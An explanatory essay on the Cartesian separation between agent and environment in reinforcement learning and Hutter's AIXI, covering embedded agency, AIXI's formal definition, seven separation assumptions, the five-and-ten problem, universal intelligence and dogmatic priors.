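# The Cartesian boundary between agent and environment in reinforcement learning and universal agents

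## What does it mean to put an agent outside its environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its theory divides every problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else in the model. The environment receives the actions and returns observations and a reward, a number that measures success. The two parts interact in no other way. The theory of universal agents, which studies how an ideal learner would act in any environment, starts from the same division. Its best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which maximises expected reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight.

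No physical machine is entirely outside its environment. A cleaning robot's program runs on a chip inside the robot, which is itself in the room it cleans. Critics call the split between agent and environment Cartesian, or dualistic, and call a system that is physically part of its environment an embedded agent. Researchers still disagree about how much the mismatch between the split and real machines matters.

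### The loop, with a cleaning robot as the case

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has sensors, an arm with a gripper, a bin and a rechargeable battery. The agent is only the component that makes the high-level decisions. At each step it reads whether the battery's charge is high or low, then chooses to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the charge is low, return to its charger. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot shuts down until someone rescues it, and the reward is −3.

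A percept is the observation and reward that arrive in one step, and the history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. For example, one policy for the can robot is to search when its charge is high and recharge when it is low.

The agent aims for the largest total reward over time, which can differ from the largest next reward. With a low battery, waiting brings in an occasional can and driving to the charger brings in none, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would never recharge. Over a whole day it could collect far fewer cans, because searching finds more than waiting but is too risky on a low battery. Suppose such a search earns a reward of 2, for two cans, when the charge lasts and −3 when it runs out. If each happens half the time, the average reward is −0.5. The agent usually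 doesn't know these odds in advance, so it has to find a good policy by trying actions and observing the results.

When the agent can see everything about the environment that affects what happens next, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The probabilities of the next situation and reward then depend only on the present situation and the chosen action. The can robot's problem is an MDP because the charge level is the only thing in the example that varies. Many real problems are only partially observable. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent in a maze that sees only what lies ahead, through noisy sensors. The same view of a door may fit many places, each of which requires a different action, so the agent has to keep an internal summary of its history and act on that.

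This scheme has remained in use through many changes of technique. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the agent–environment loop in its first chapter and goes on to cover today's reasoning models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also uses MDPs and partially observable MDPs to describe agents based on large language models. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model can be part of either the agent or the environment.

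### Why critics call the picture Cartesian

The French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) argued that mind and body have completely different natures, so each could exist without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* explains that this makes it hard to see how a decision can raise a hand, or how a sense organ can produce a sensation. Descartes thought the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain, played the central role. In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland* describes it, the soul moves the gland simply by willing something, and the gland's motion drives fine "animal spirits" through the nerves to the muscles. In the other direction, stimulation of the sense organs forms a pattern on the gland's surface, which the soul perceives. He chose this gland because he could find no other part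 of the brain that was not double.

The interface in reinforcement learning, which consists of fixed sets of possible actions and percepts, is much like this. It is a single narrow channel that carries commands out and sensations in. The label "Cartesian" fits this model better than it fits Descartes's own views, though. He also described the soul as joined to the whole body, and according to the Stanford article, it is doubtful that he held the theory of mind–body interaction now named after him.

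*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls a model Cartesian if it treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe. In such a model, the reasoner can perceive physical processes and perhaps alter them, but it is not one of them. The essay illustrates this with two abstract computers that take turns. One is the agent and the other stands for the rest of the world. Whatever one writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape, and neither can affect the other in any other way.

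### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the contrast through two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. His only contact with the game is through a screen and buttons, so the game amounts to a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He works out what the game would return for each possible input and picks the input with the best result. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain and he can treat himself as an unchanging atom.

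Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Which action she takes is a fact about that world, so she has no function into which she can plug each possible action. Since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to call that one better than the others. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it, let alone a large collection of rival models to test against each other. She can alter herself, so she has to consider whether the altered Emmy will still pursue what she wants now. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, and problems can arise inside her, for example when a process she sets up to solve a sub-problem begins to work against her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these difficulties as separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear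 which outputs are the agent's own.

AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. It differs in kind from its surroundings because it is incomputable, while any environment it considers could in principle run on a computer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also compare it to a person playing a video game, and call it a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it. AIXI can still learn with a fixed policy, because a policy gives an action after every possible history and so already covers all the ways the agent's behaviour will change with experience. A fixed policy excludes changes to the agent that do not come through the history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts closer to Emmy's situation, with a single process, a "universe", that generates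 both the agent's actions and its percepts.

### The same robot as a physical object

The can robot is in Emmy's position. The textbook example includes its battery as part of the environment, along with a penalty for running flat. But the battery also powers the chip that computes the agent's choices, so the agent can't choose anything while the battery is flat. In the model, a flat battery brings one bad reward, and the next decision follows as usual. A modeller can represent a permanent breakdown with what Murphy calls an absorbing state, a final condition that yields no further reward, but this describes the reward and not the fact that the agent has stopped. The example also leaves out the charge used in deciding. Only searching runs the battery down, whereas on a mobile robot, according to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), computing and moving draw on the same store of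 energy.

The processor heats up as it works, and when it gets too hot the system slows it down. The same survey notes that a vision program that starts out at nearly 30 images a second may settle at a much lower rate, which makes the robot's control decisions late. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) deals with a robot in a Phoenix summer whose software picks a larger or smaller recognition model for each camera image. Such selectors usually react to delays, but in hot weather the delays appear only after the selector's own earlier choices have heated the chip. Nothing like this can happen in the basic two-box picture, where a choice takes no time, the environment waits for the action, and the computation behind the action has no effect on the world.

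The robot's memory chip stores a record of where it has been and where the charger is. In the model, this record changes only when the agent updates it after a new percept. But a voltage fault can wipe the real chip without any observation revealing the loss, so the robot carries on with a gap in its memory. Bensinger makes the same point with a pill that erases memories. People can easily imagine such a pill, but an agent whose hypotheses are all about which symbols will arrive next cannot express the idea.

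Finally, the policy is a file that a technician can replace overnight, so that the robot follows a different rule in the morning. In *Embedded Agency*, a Cambridge talk that shares its title with the MIRI survey, Garriga Alonso (2019) explains more generally that the deciding algorithm runs on something in the world, a brain or a computer, and that changes to that thing can change the algorithm. The robot could even change its own algorithm if its gripper caught the cable to its circuit board. In the two-box picture, by contrast, actions change the environment and affect the agent only through the percepts that come back.

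### A false description and a useful model

The picture is false as a literal account of the robot, and the people who use it do not claim otherwise. Sutton and Barto call their framework "a considerable abstraction". They concede that it may not usefully represent every learning problem, but point out that it has worked widely. Bensinger, a critic, accepts the distinction between agent and environment but calls it "a pragmatic and artificial one". MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the last part of the series on Alexei and Emmy, also describes dualism as an approximation, not a realistic framework for general-purpose machines.

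People dispute when the approximation is good enough. In the one narrow case tested in the heat experiments, whether leaving out the chip's thermal state did harm depended on the deadline. With the air between 45 and 55 °C and a tight deadline for each image, a selector that allowed for the chip's remaining thermal margin missed fewer deadlines than one that relied on its estimate of delays. The gap was 3.9 to 7.5 percentage points, and it appeared on all seven recorded traces in the test. With 25% more time per image, throttling did little damage, and the delay-based selector did more useful work on time.

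The improved selector can also be divided into agent and environment, with the chip's temperature as part of the environment and the choice of recognition model as the action. Sutton and Barto's account permits this, since they allow purely computational actions and usually place a robot's motors and sensors in the environment. A modeller can therefore often repair an omission by moving the boundary inwards, though deciding where it should go is a separate problem. Whatever stays on the agent's side still runs on hardware, so a program that manages the chip's heat also produces a little of it.

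The boundary may also limit what the agent itself can believe. An engineer who models the can robot with two boxes still knows about the technician and the voltage fault, and can plan for both. Bensinger argues that an agent whose own hypotheses all have the two-box form cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil will destroy it, and will avoid such dangers only where its programmers foresaw them. V_V, a commenter on the essay, doubted that the distinction is so fundamental, arguing that people start with a dualistic view of themselves and revise it as evidence comes in, and that a sufficiently capable agent could learn a model of itself in the same way. Whether an agent could do so depends largely on whether its hypotheses include such a model in the first place, which is a mathematical question for AIXI and partly an empirical one for a trained robot.

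To judge the Cartesian boundary, we therefore need to answer several questions. What do the theories assume about the interface, turn-taking, and the agent's memory, computation and survival? Which results depend on those assumptions? When a body, a note left in the world, slow thinking, waste heat or a rewritten program breaks one of them, can a modeller accommodate this by redrawing the boundary? Does AIXI still count as a theory of ideal intelligence if no physical machine could be separate from its environment in the way AIXI is? If a theory puts the agent back inside the world, how much of what made Alexei easy to understand can it keep?

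## What do history-based reinforcement learning and AIXI assume about the interface?

The can robot's problem is a Markov decision process, so its next percept depends only on the present charge and the chosen action. In history-based reinforcement learning, also called general reinforcement learning, the next percept can depend on the full history of actions and percepts. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* introduced AIXI in March 2000 as an agent for this setting. The environment may change over time, hide most of its state and contain traps the agent cannot recover from. The theory still separates agent from environment, and it represents each part of that division explicitly in its mathematics.

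### Histories, policies and environments

At step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$ from a set $\mathcal{E}$, where $o_t$ is an observation and $r_t$ is a reward. The history before step $t$ is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets. Its observations are camera and sensor data, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

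Leike writes both sides as conditional probabilities: $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ for the policy and $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for the environment, which gives the probability of each percept after a history and the latest action. When a policy and an environment interact, the probability of a whole history is the product of all these terms, and the terms fall into two groups:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \underbrace{\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})}_{\text{policy part}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}_{\text{environment part}}$$

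Suppose the can robot searches with probability 0.9 at the first step and 0.8 at the second, and each search finds a can half the time. The probability that it searches twice and finds a can only the first time is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18. The policy part of this product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the environment part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the robot always searched, the policy part would be 1 and the environment part would still be 0.25.

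The product by itself assumes very little, because the chain rule of probability splits any distribution over sequences into such terms. The substantive assumption is that the policy and environment are separate objects, so a modeller can pair any policy with any environment. Wyeth and Hutter define one operation that combines a policy and an environment into a distribution over histories, and another that obtains an environment from such a distribution by keeping only the percept terms. The second operation requires every history to have positive probability, since a distribution that rules out an action contains no information about what would follow it. A theory that starts from the environment avoids this problem, because $\nu$ already specifies the percept probabilities after every action.

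### Why percepts cannot depend on future actions

Multiplying the environment's terms gives the probability of a sequence of percepts for a given sequence of actions, written $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$. The double bar separates the percepts from the actions, which the environment receives as inputs without assigning them probabilities. Leike warns against reading this expression as an ordinary conditional probability, because an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

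In Hutter's original definition, the environment takes as input an infinite sequence of actions, including those the agent has not yet taken. The definition therefore needs an explicit chronological condition, which requires the first $t$ percepts to have the same probabilities under any two action sequences that agree up to step $t$. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) calls this the natural constraint that an action does not affect earlier observations.

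For example, a machine that rewards the can robot on Monday according to whether it actually searches on Tuesday would break the condition. A person who rewards it on Monday according to a guess about Tuesday, based on the robot's record, would not break the condition, because even a very accurate guess depends only on the past.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also describes the interface mechanically, as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes) connected like the pair in Bensinger's essay. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, and each has a work tape that the other cannot access.

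### Building AIXI

An agent that knew the true environment could find its best action by working backwards from the end of its life. At the last step, it would pick the action with the highest expected reward. At the step before, it would pick the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it then acted optimally at the last step, and so on back to the present. The calculation averages over percepts, which the environment supplies, and maximises over actions, which the agent supplies. Hutter says there is "nothing remarkable" in this calculation, which is standard decision theory.

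The averaging and maximising have to alternate, because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. Suppose actions and rewards are 0 or 1, and the reward either always equals the action or is always its opposite, with equal probability. An agent that had to fix two actions in advance could expect a total reward of 1, whichever actions it picked. If it can see the first reward before choosing again, it can expect 1.5. The first action earns 0.5 on average, and its reward reveals the rule, so the agent can then choose an action that earns 1.

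AIXI does not know the true environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program can generate. A universal Turing machine $U$, which can run any program, takes a program $q$ and the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Leike considers the restriction to computable environments weak, since current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and no evidence suggests that the universe is uncomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the class includes environments that contain living intelligences, as long as those are computable.

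Some programs stop, or run forever without printing another percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines a semimeasure as assigning each sequence a probability at least as large as the total for all its one-step continuations. In an ordinary probability distribution, the two are equal. The paper interprets the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies.

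AIXI then gives each program a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter traces this weighting to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest. Program lengths depend on the choice of $U$. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each length, but Leike proves that an unlucky choice can still make AIXI behave very badly.

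The universal mixture, $\xi$, is the weighted sum over all these programs, and it serves as AIXI's belief about the environment:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum covers every program whose output begins with the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when it receives the actions $a_{1:t}$. Each program is deterministic, but the mixture also covers random environments. For example, a fair coin corresponds to a large family of programs, each with a different sequence of heads and tails written into it. The programs that output heads on the next toss make up half of the family's weight.

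Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, combines the mixture with the alternating calculation to define AIXI in one line. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ in response to the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. The part of these sequences before cycle $k$ is the actual history, and the rest is one possible future. AIXI learns because programs that fail to reproduce the past percepts drop out of the sum. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$.

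Each $\sum_{o_ir_i}$ then averages over the possible percepts in cycle $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ selects the best action for that cycle. The first operator is an $\arg\max$, which returns the best action rather than its value. The weights need not add up to one, because dividing them all by the same total would not change which action is best. This version has a fixed lifetime $m$, while other versions have an infinite lifetime and discount later rewards so that the total stays finite.

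As Genewein and colleagues explain, an action that reduces AIXI's uncertainty can raise its expected future reward. The formula already includes this benefit and contains no separate instruction to explore. AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

### One belief update

The same learning rule is easier to follow with only two candidates. In environment A, the reward always equals the action, which is 0 or 1. In environment B, the reward is the result of a fair coin toss, whatever the action. The agent starts with a weight of 1/2 on each, takes action 1 and receives reward 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* writes the general rule for such an update as

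$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

An environment's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the percept, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to that percept. Environment A assigned this reward a probability of 1, and B assigned it 1/2, so the mixture's probability was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The new weight of A is 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3, and the new weight of B is 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3.

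| Stage | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After action 1, before the reward | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After reward 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After another action 1 and reward 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The action alone did not change the probabilities of A and B, because the rule includes the probability of the percept given the action but not the probability of the action itself. Including the action's probability would make no difference as long as the agent follows the same policy in both environments. If the policy chose action 1 with probability 0.7, the terms for A and B would both be multiplied by 0.7, and the factor would cancel out. The action's probability would matter only if the agent thought it was more likely to choose action 1 in one environment than in the other, which can happen when an agent models its own actions as part of the world.

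The action still affects what the agent can learn from the reward. If the agent had taken action 0 and received reward 1, that would have ruled out A, reducing its weight to zero. The update also shows how AIXI's deterministic programs can represent a random environment. The observed reward eliminates half of the coin's programs by weight, which has the same effect as multiplying B's weight by 1/2.

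### Seven separation assumptions

Genewein and colleagues name three core assumptions of AIXI: a computable environment, prior weights that favour simplicity, and a time horizon or discounting scheme. None of these concerns the interface. Leike lists some implicit assumptions, such as bounded rewards and finite sets of actions and percepts, and separately describes the set-up as "dualistic". The definitions above contain seven assumptions about the separation between agent and environment.

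| Assumption | What it means | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface | The possible actions and percepts never change | The sets $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{E}$, which the modeller chooses before the first step |
| Turn-taking | Each action comes before one percept, and the environment waits for it | The order $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ and the chronological condition |
| Closed channel | Agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts | The inputs of $\pi$ and $\nu$, which contain nothing but the history and, for $\nu$, the latest action |
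| Private state | Neither side can read or alter the other's memory or workings | The separate work tapes, and the complete and correct history that $\pi$ always receives |
| Free computation | Choosing an action takes no time, energy or reward | The $\arg\max$, which the agent completes within a single cycle |
| Single lasting agent | One agent acts at every step and collects all the reward | The same $\pi$ at every step, and the sum of rewards up to a lifetime $m$ that no action can change |
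| Free choice | The agent can take any action, and its choice is not evidence about the environment | The maximum over all of $\mathcal{A}$, and the absence of a probability for actions in the belief update |

A fixed interface can be large. Hutter has in mind an agent that exchanges about 65,000 bits with its environment in each cycle and lives for about four billion cycles, far too few to try every possible action. He argues that a large enough interface can serve any purpose, though the agent then has more to learn. An agent that plays tic-tac-toe through a camera and a screen has to learn to see and draw as well as to play. A modeller could reserve some percepts for a sensor that an engineer will install later, but would have to do so from the start.

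Turn-taking can also model the many games in which both players move at once. Hutter does this by withholding the agent's latest action from the environment until the agent has received its percept. Leike accepts that dividing the world's continuous change into steps looks unnatural, but points out that a robot's electronics also run at discrete frequencies. Under both approaches, the environment still cannot change while the agent is deciding.

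Heat from the can robot's processor breaks the closed channel assumption because it affects the room without being an action. The private state assumption fails if a voltage fault wipes the memory chip, because the policy then works from something other than the true history. This second failure never happens to AIXI, which remembers its entire history perfectly.

Hutter deliberately ignores computing time, and calls its separation from learning efficiency one of the theory's key insights. He illustrates this with an encrypted message. The public key and the encrypted text contain enough information to recover the message, but doing so may require factoring a large number, which could take impractically long. AIXI would learn to read such messages after very little experience, because its computing time is unlimited.

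He also designed a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, that considers only programs up to a length $l$ that run for at most a time $t$ in each cycle. Its computing time per cycle is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of permitted length doubles it. Leike proved that AIXI itself is not even limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. Hutter had described it as limit-computable in 2012. Programs that settle on an action in this way do exist for agents whose expected reward is as close to AIXI's as one likes.

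The assumption of a single lasting agent is clearest in how Hutter treats a robot's death. He models a robot with a flat battery as receiving zero reward from then on, much like an agent in Murphy's absorbing state. The sum of rewards still runs to $m$, and the policy still has an action for every remaining cycle.

Free choice is the least visible of the seven assumptions, partly because it involves an omission. The formula compares all of the agent's possible actions, including those it will never take, and holds the environment's probabilities constant throughout the comparison. It does not represent whatever physical process produces the choice.

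### What ordinary Markov decision processes share

An MDP is an environment for which $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}a_t)$. This condition restricts the environment but keeps it separate from the agent, so MDPs share all seven assumptions, two of them in modified form.

The interface can vary a little because the available actions may depend on the state, as the can-collecting robot's option to recharge does, but this variation is part of the model from the start. Only the agent has a private state, since it sees the environment's full state while its own workings stay hidden. Partially observable MDPs let the environment have hidden state again. Leike notes that they can represent any history-based environment if they are allowed infinitely many states, because each possible history can be treated as a separate state.

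Objections to the separation itself therefore apply to ordinary reinforcement learning as much as to AIXI. Leike observes that even an MDP requires the agent to be more powerful than the environment, because a learning agent's actions depend on more of the past than the latest step. The gap is larger for AIXI, which is incomputable. As Genewein and colleagues point out, this places AIXI outside its own class of environments, so it cannot consider itself part of one. This result does not follow from the interface alone, since an ordinary learning program with the same interface is computable, and a computable environment could contain a copy of it. AIXI is excluded because it is assumed to have unlimited computation, which allows it to perform calculations that no program in its class of environments could carry out.

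## What does the separation make easier?

The seven assumptions are false of any physical machine, but accepting them gives a modeller five benefits. A theory that treats the agent as part of the world has to recover these benefits another way or do without them.

| Benefit | What it means | Main assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined alternatives | Every action has outcome probabilities, even if the agent never takes it | Fixed interface, closed channel, free choice |
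| A solvable optimum | Working backwards from the last step gives the best policy | Turn-taking, free computation, single lasting agent |
| Beliefs unmoved by one's own choice | Choosing an action does not change the agent's view of which environment it is in | Free choice, private state |
| Comparable agents | Different agents can face exactly the same environment | Fixed interface, closed channel, private state, free computation |
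| Learning guarantees | Theorems show that the agent's predictions become accurate | Closed channel, private state, single lasting agent |

A small example illustrates the first three. An agent opens one of two doors at each of two steps. The left door always gives a reward of 0.4. The right door gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely.

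### Solving the two-door problem backwards

The calculation begins with the second step, when only one reward remains. If the agent opened the right door first and received 1, it should open it again for another 1. If it received 0, it should switch to the left door for 0.4. If it opened the left door first, it has learned nothing about the right door, which is still worth 0.5 on average, so it should open the right door next.

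The agent can now calculate the value of its first step. Opening the right door first is worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.4) = 1.2. Opening the left door and then the right is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and opening the left door twice is worth 0.8. Opening the right door first is therefore worth 0.3 more than opening the left door first, because its immediate expected reward is 0.1 higher and what the agent learns from it adds 0.2 to the expected reward of the second step.

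The same calculation works for any environment $\nu$ and any fixed lifetime:

$$V^*_\nu(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)\,\big[r + V^*_\nu(hae)\big]$$

Here $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the best achievable value after a history $h$, and it is zero after the last step. For an infinite lifetime, Leike shows that an optimal policy exists in every environment if rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the discount weights have a finite sum. The agent can also stop planning at some distant step and lose at most the share of the discount weights beyond that step.

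This method relies on the same agent acting at both steps. If a technician replaced the program between the steps with one that always opens the left door, opening the right door first would be worth only 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The method also relies on computation using up no reward. If planning did use up reward, the agent would first have to work out whether planning was worthwhile, and that calculation would use up reward too.

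### Why the environment needs its own specification

The agent had to evaluate plans that it then rejected, so a probability distribution over complete histories would not have been enough. Suppose a modeller had only such a distribution, taken from an agent that always opens the left door. It assigns probability 1 to two rewards of 0.4, whether the right door is good or bad. To find the chance that the right door gives a reward of 1, the modeller would divide the probability of opening it and receiving 1 by the probability of opening it. Both probabilities are 0, so the result is undefined.

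Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is certain what it will do runs into the same division by zero if it calculates the value of other actions by ordinary conditional probability. Their five-and-ten problem shows that an agent reasoning by logical proof can do worse. The agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its universe, and it searches for proofs about how much each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so brings more, and otherwise it takes the $10.

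If the agent finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing, it takes the $5. The statement "the agent takes the $10" is then false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. So the claim it proved is true. The agent can itself prove that if the claim is provable, then the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

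A Cartesian agent avoids this trap because the environment specifies what the $10 is worth independently of what the agent does.

### Choices that are not evidence

The two-door calculation kept the chance that the right door is good at one half, whichever door the agent was considering. An agent that treated its own choice as evidence would get different values. Suppose it believes that agents like itself open the right door first 80% of the time when that door is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. Choosing the right door first would raise the chance that the door is good to 0.8, and the plan's value to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.68. Choosing the left door first would lower that chance to 0.2, so the agent would open the left door again, for a total of 0.8.

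The gap between the two first steps has grown from 0.3 to 0.88, although the agent has seen nothing new behind either door. The separation prevents this because a Cartesian agent changes its beliefs only when it receives a percept.

This is an advantage only if the assumptions hold. If someone had read the agent's program and chosen which door would be right based on what the agent would do, the agent's choice would be evidence about the door, and an agent that ignored the connection would misjudge its chances. Assuming that the agent's state is private rules out this case.

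### Putting different agents in the same environment

Since any policy can be paired with any environment, a modeller can give several agents the same problem and compare their rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a general measure. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formally as

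$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit keeps the sum finite without a discount factor, which would impose the same time horizon on every agent.

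Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with a series of agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. It still fails in an environment that rewards the agent for alternating between two actions, because it does not take its previous action into account. A version with a longer memory succeeds there, and a version that also plans two steps ahead succeeds in environments where a reward requires a short-term sacrifice. AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure weights environments the same way AIXI does.

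An agent's score depends only on its policy, so a lookup table and a program that reasons for a very long time before every move get the same score if they choose the same actions. This is convenient for the theory, but it leaves out speed and energy use, which matter a great deal for physical machines.

Legg and Hutter also stress that they offer a definition, not a practical test, because no program can compute $K$. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, so building a test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights.

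### What AIXI is guaranteed to learn

AIXI's main learning guarantee concerns the value of the policy it follows. For any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in AIXI's class, Leike proves that

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. The first term is the future reward that the agent expects under its universal mixture $\xi$, and the second is the future reward it should expect given the true environment. The result has two important conditions. The true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability, and the history must come from following $\pi$ in that environment.

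The proof uses the separation directly. The mixture is a weighted sum that includes $\mu$, so the probability it gives to any sequence of percepts is at least $w(\mu)$, the initial weight of $\mu$, times the true probability. Multiplying both sides by the policy's action probabilities gives the same inequality for complete histories:

$$\xi^{\pi}(h) \geq w(\mu)\,\mu^{\pi}(h)$$

If the true environment starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture never assigns a history less than a thousandth of its true probability. Persistent prediction errors would eventually push the mixture's probability below this limit, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

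Because the same policy appears on both sides, the agent needs no hypothesis about its own policy. The theorem therefore covers AIXI, even though AIXI's hypotheses cannot include AIXI itself. An agent that also had to learn to predict its own actions would need realizability for itself as well as for its environment.

The guarantee holds only on-policy, meaning on histories the agent's own policy produces. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem believes there is only a 20% chance that the right door is good. Opening it first has an expected reward of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, less than the 0.8 from opening the left door twice. The agent therefore opens the left door twice and receives exactly the 0.8 it predicted, even if opening the right door twice would have given 2. With a third step, trying the right door first would have an expected reward of 1.24, slightly more than the 1.2 from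 opening only the left door.

A longer lifetime can therefore encourage exploration, but it does not guarantee enough of it. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour in some computable environments. Leike explains that this happens because AIXI eventually stops exploring. If the right door becomes good after the agent has tried it for the last time, the agent will not discover the change.

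This conflicts with a broader claim in *Universal Intelligence*, that AIXI reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent could. The claim refers to a theorem of Hutter's. Leike says the theorem has caused "great confusion" because its original statement was unclear about which histories it covers. It assumes there are policies that approach the best possible value in every environment of the class, on the history that actually occurs. Such policies exist for finite MDPs in which every policy keeps returning to every state, if the agent's planning horizon keeps growing, but not for the class of all computable environments.

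### Optimal by whose standard?

The separation makes it possible to calculate the best policy for a given set of initial weights, but it does not determine those weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the weights matter for AIXI, where they depend on the reference machine.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic" machine for any computable policy. The machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives no reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the expected reward from doing so stays above a small threshold. It cannot correct this belief through experience, because it would have to deviate to test it. For example, if the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third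 of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

The dogmatic machine need not look extreme by the usual standard, which is how many extra bits a program from the original machine needs to run on it. With a threshold of one thousandth, that number is at most ten. When a learner only predicts a sequence and takes no actions, changing machines adds only a limited number of errors, but an agent that acts can lose reward forever because its beliefs also determine what evidence it sees.

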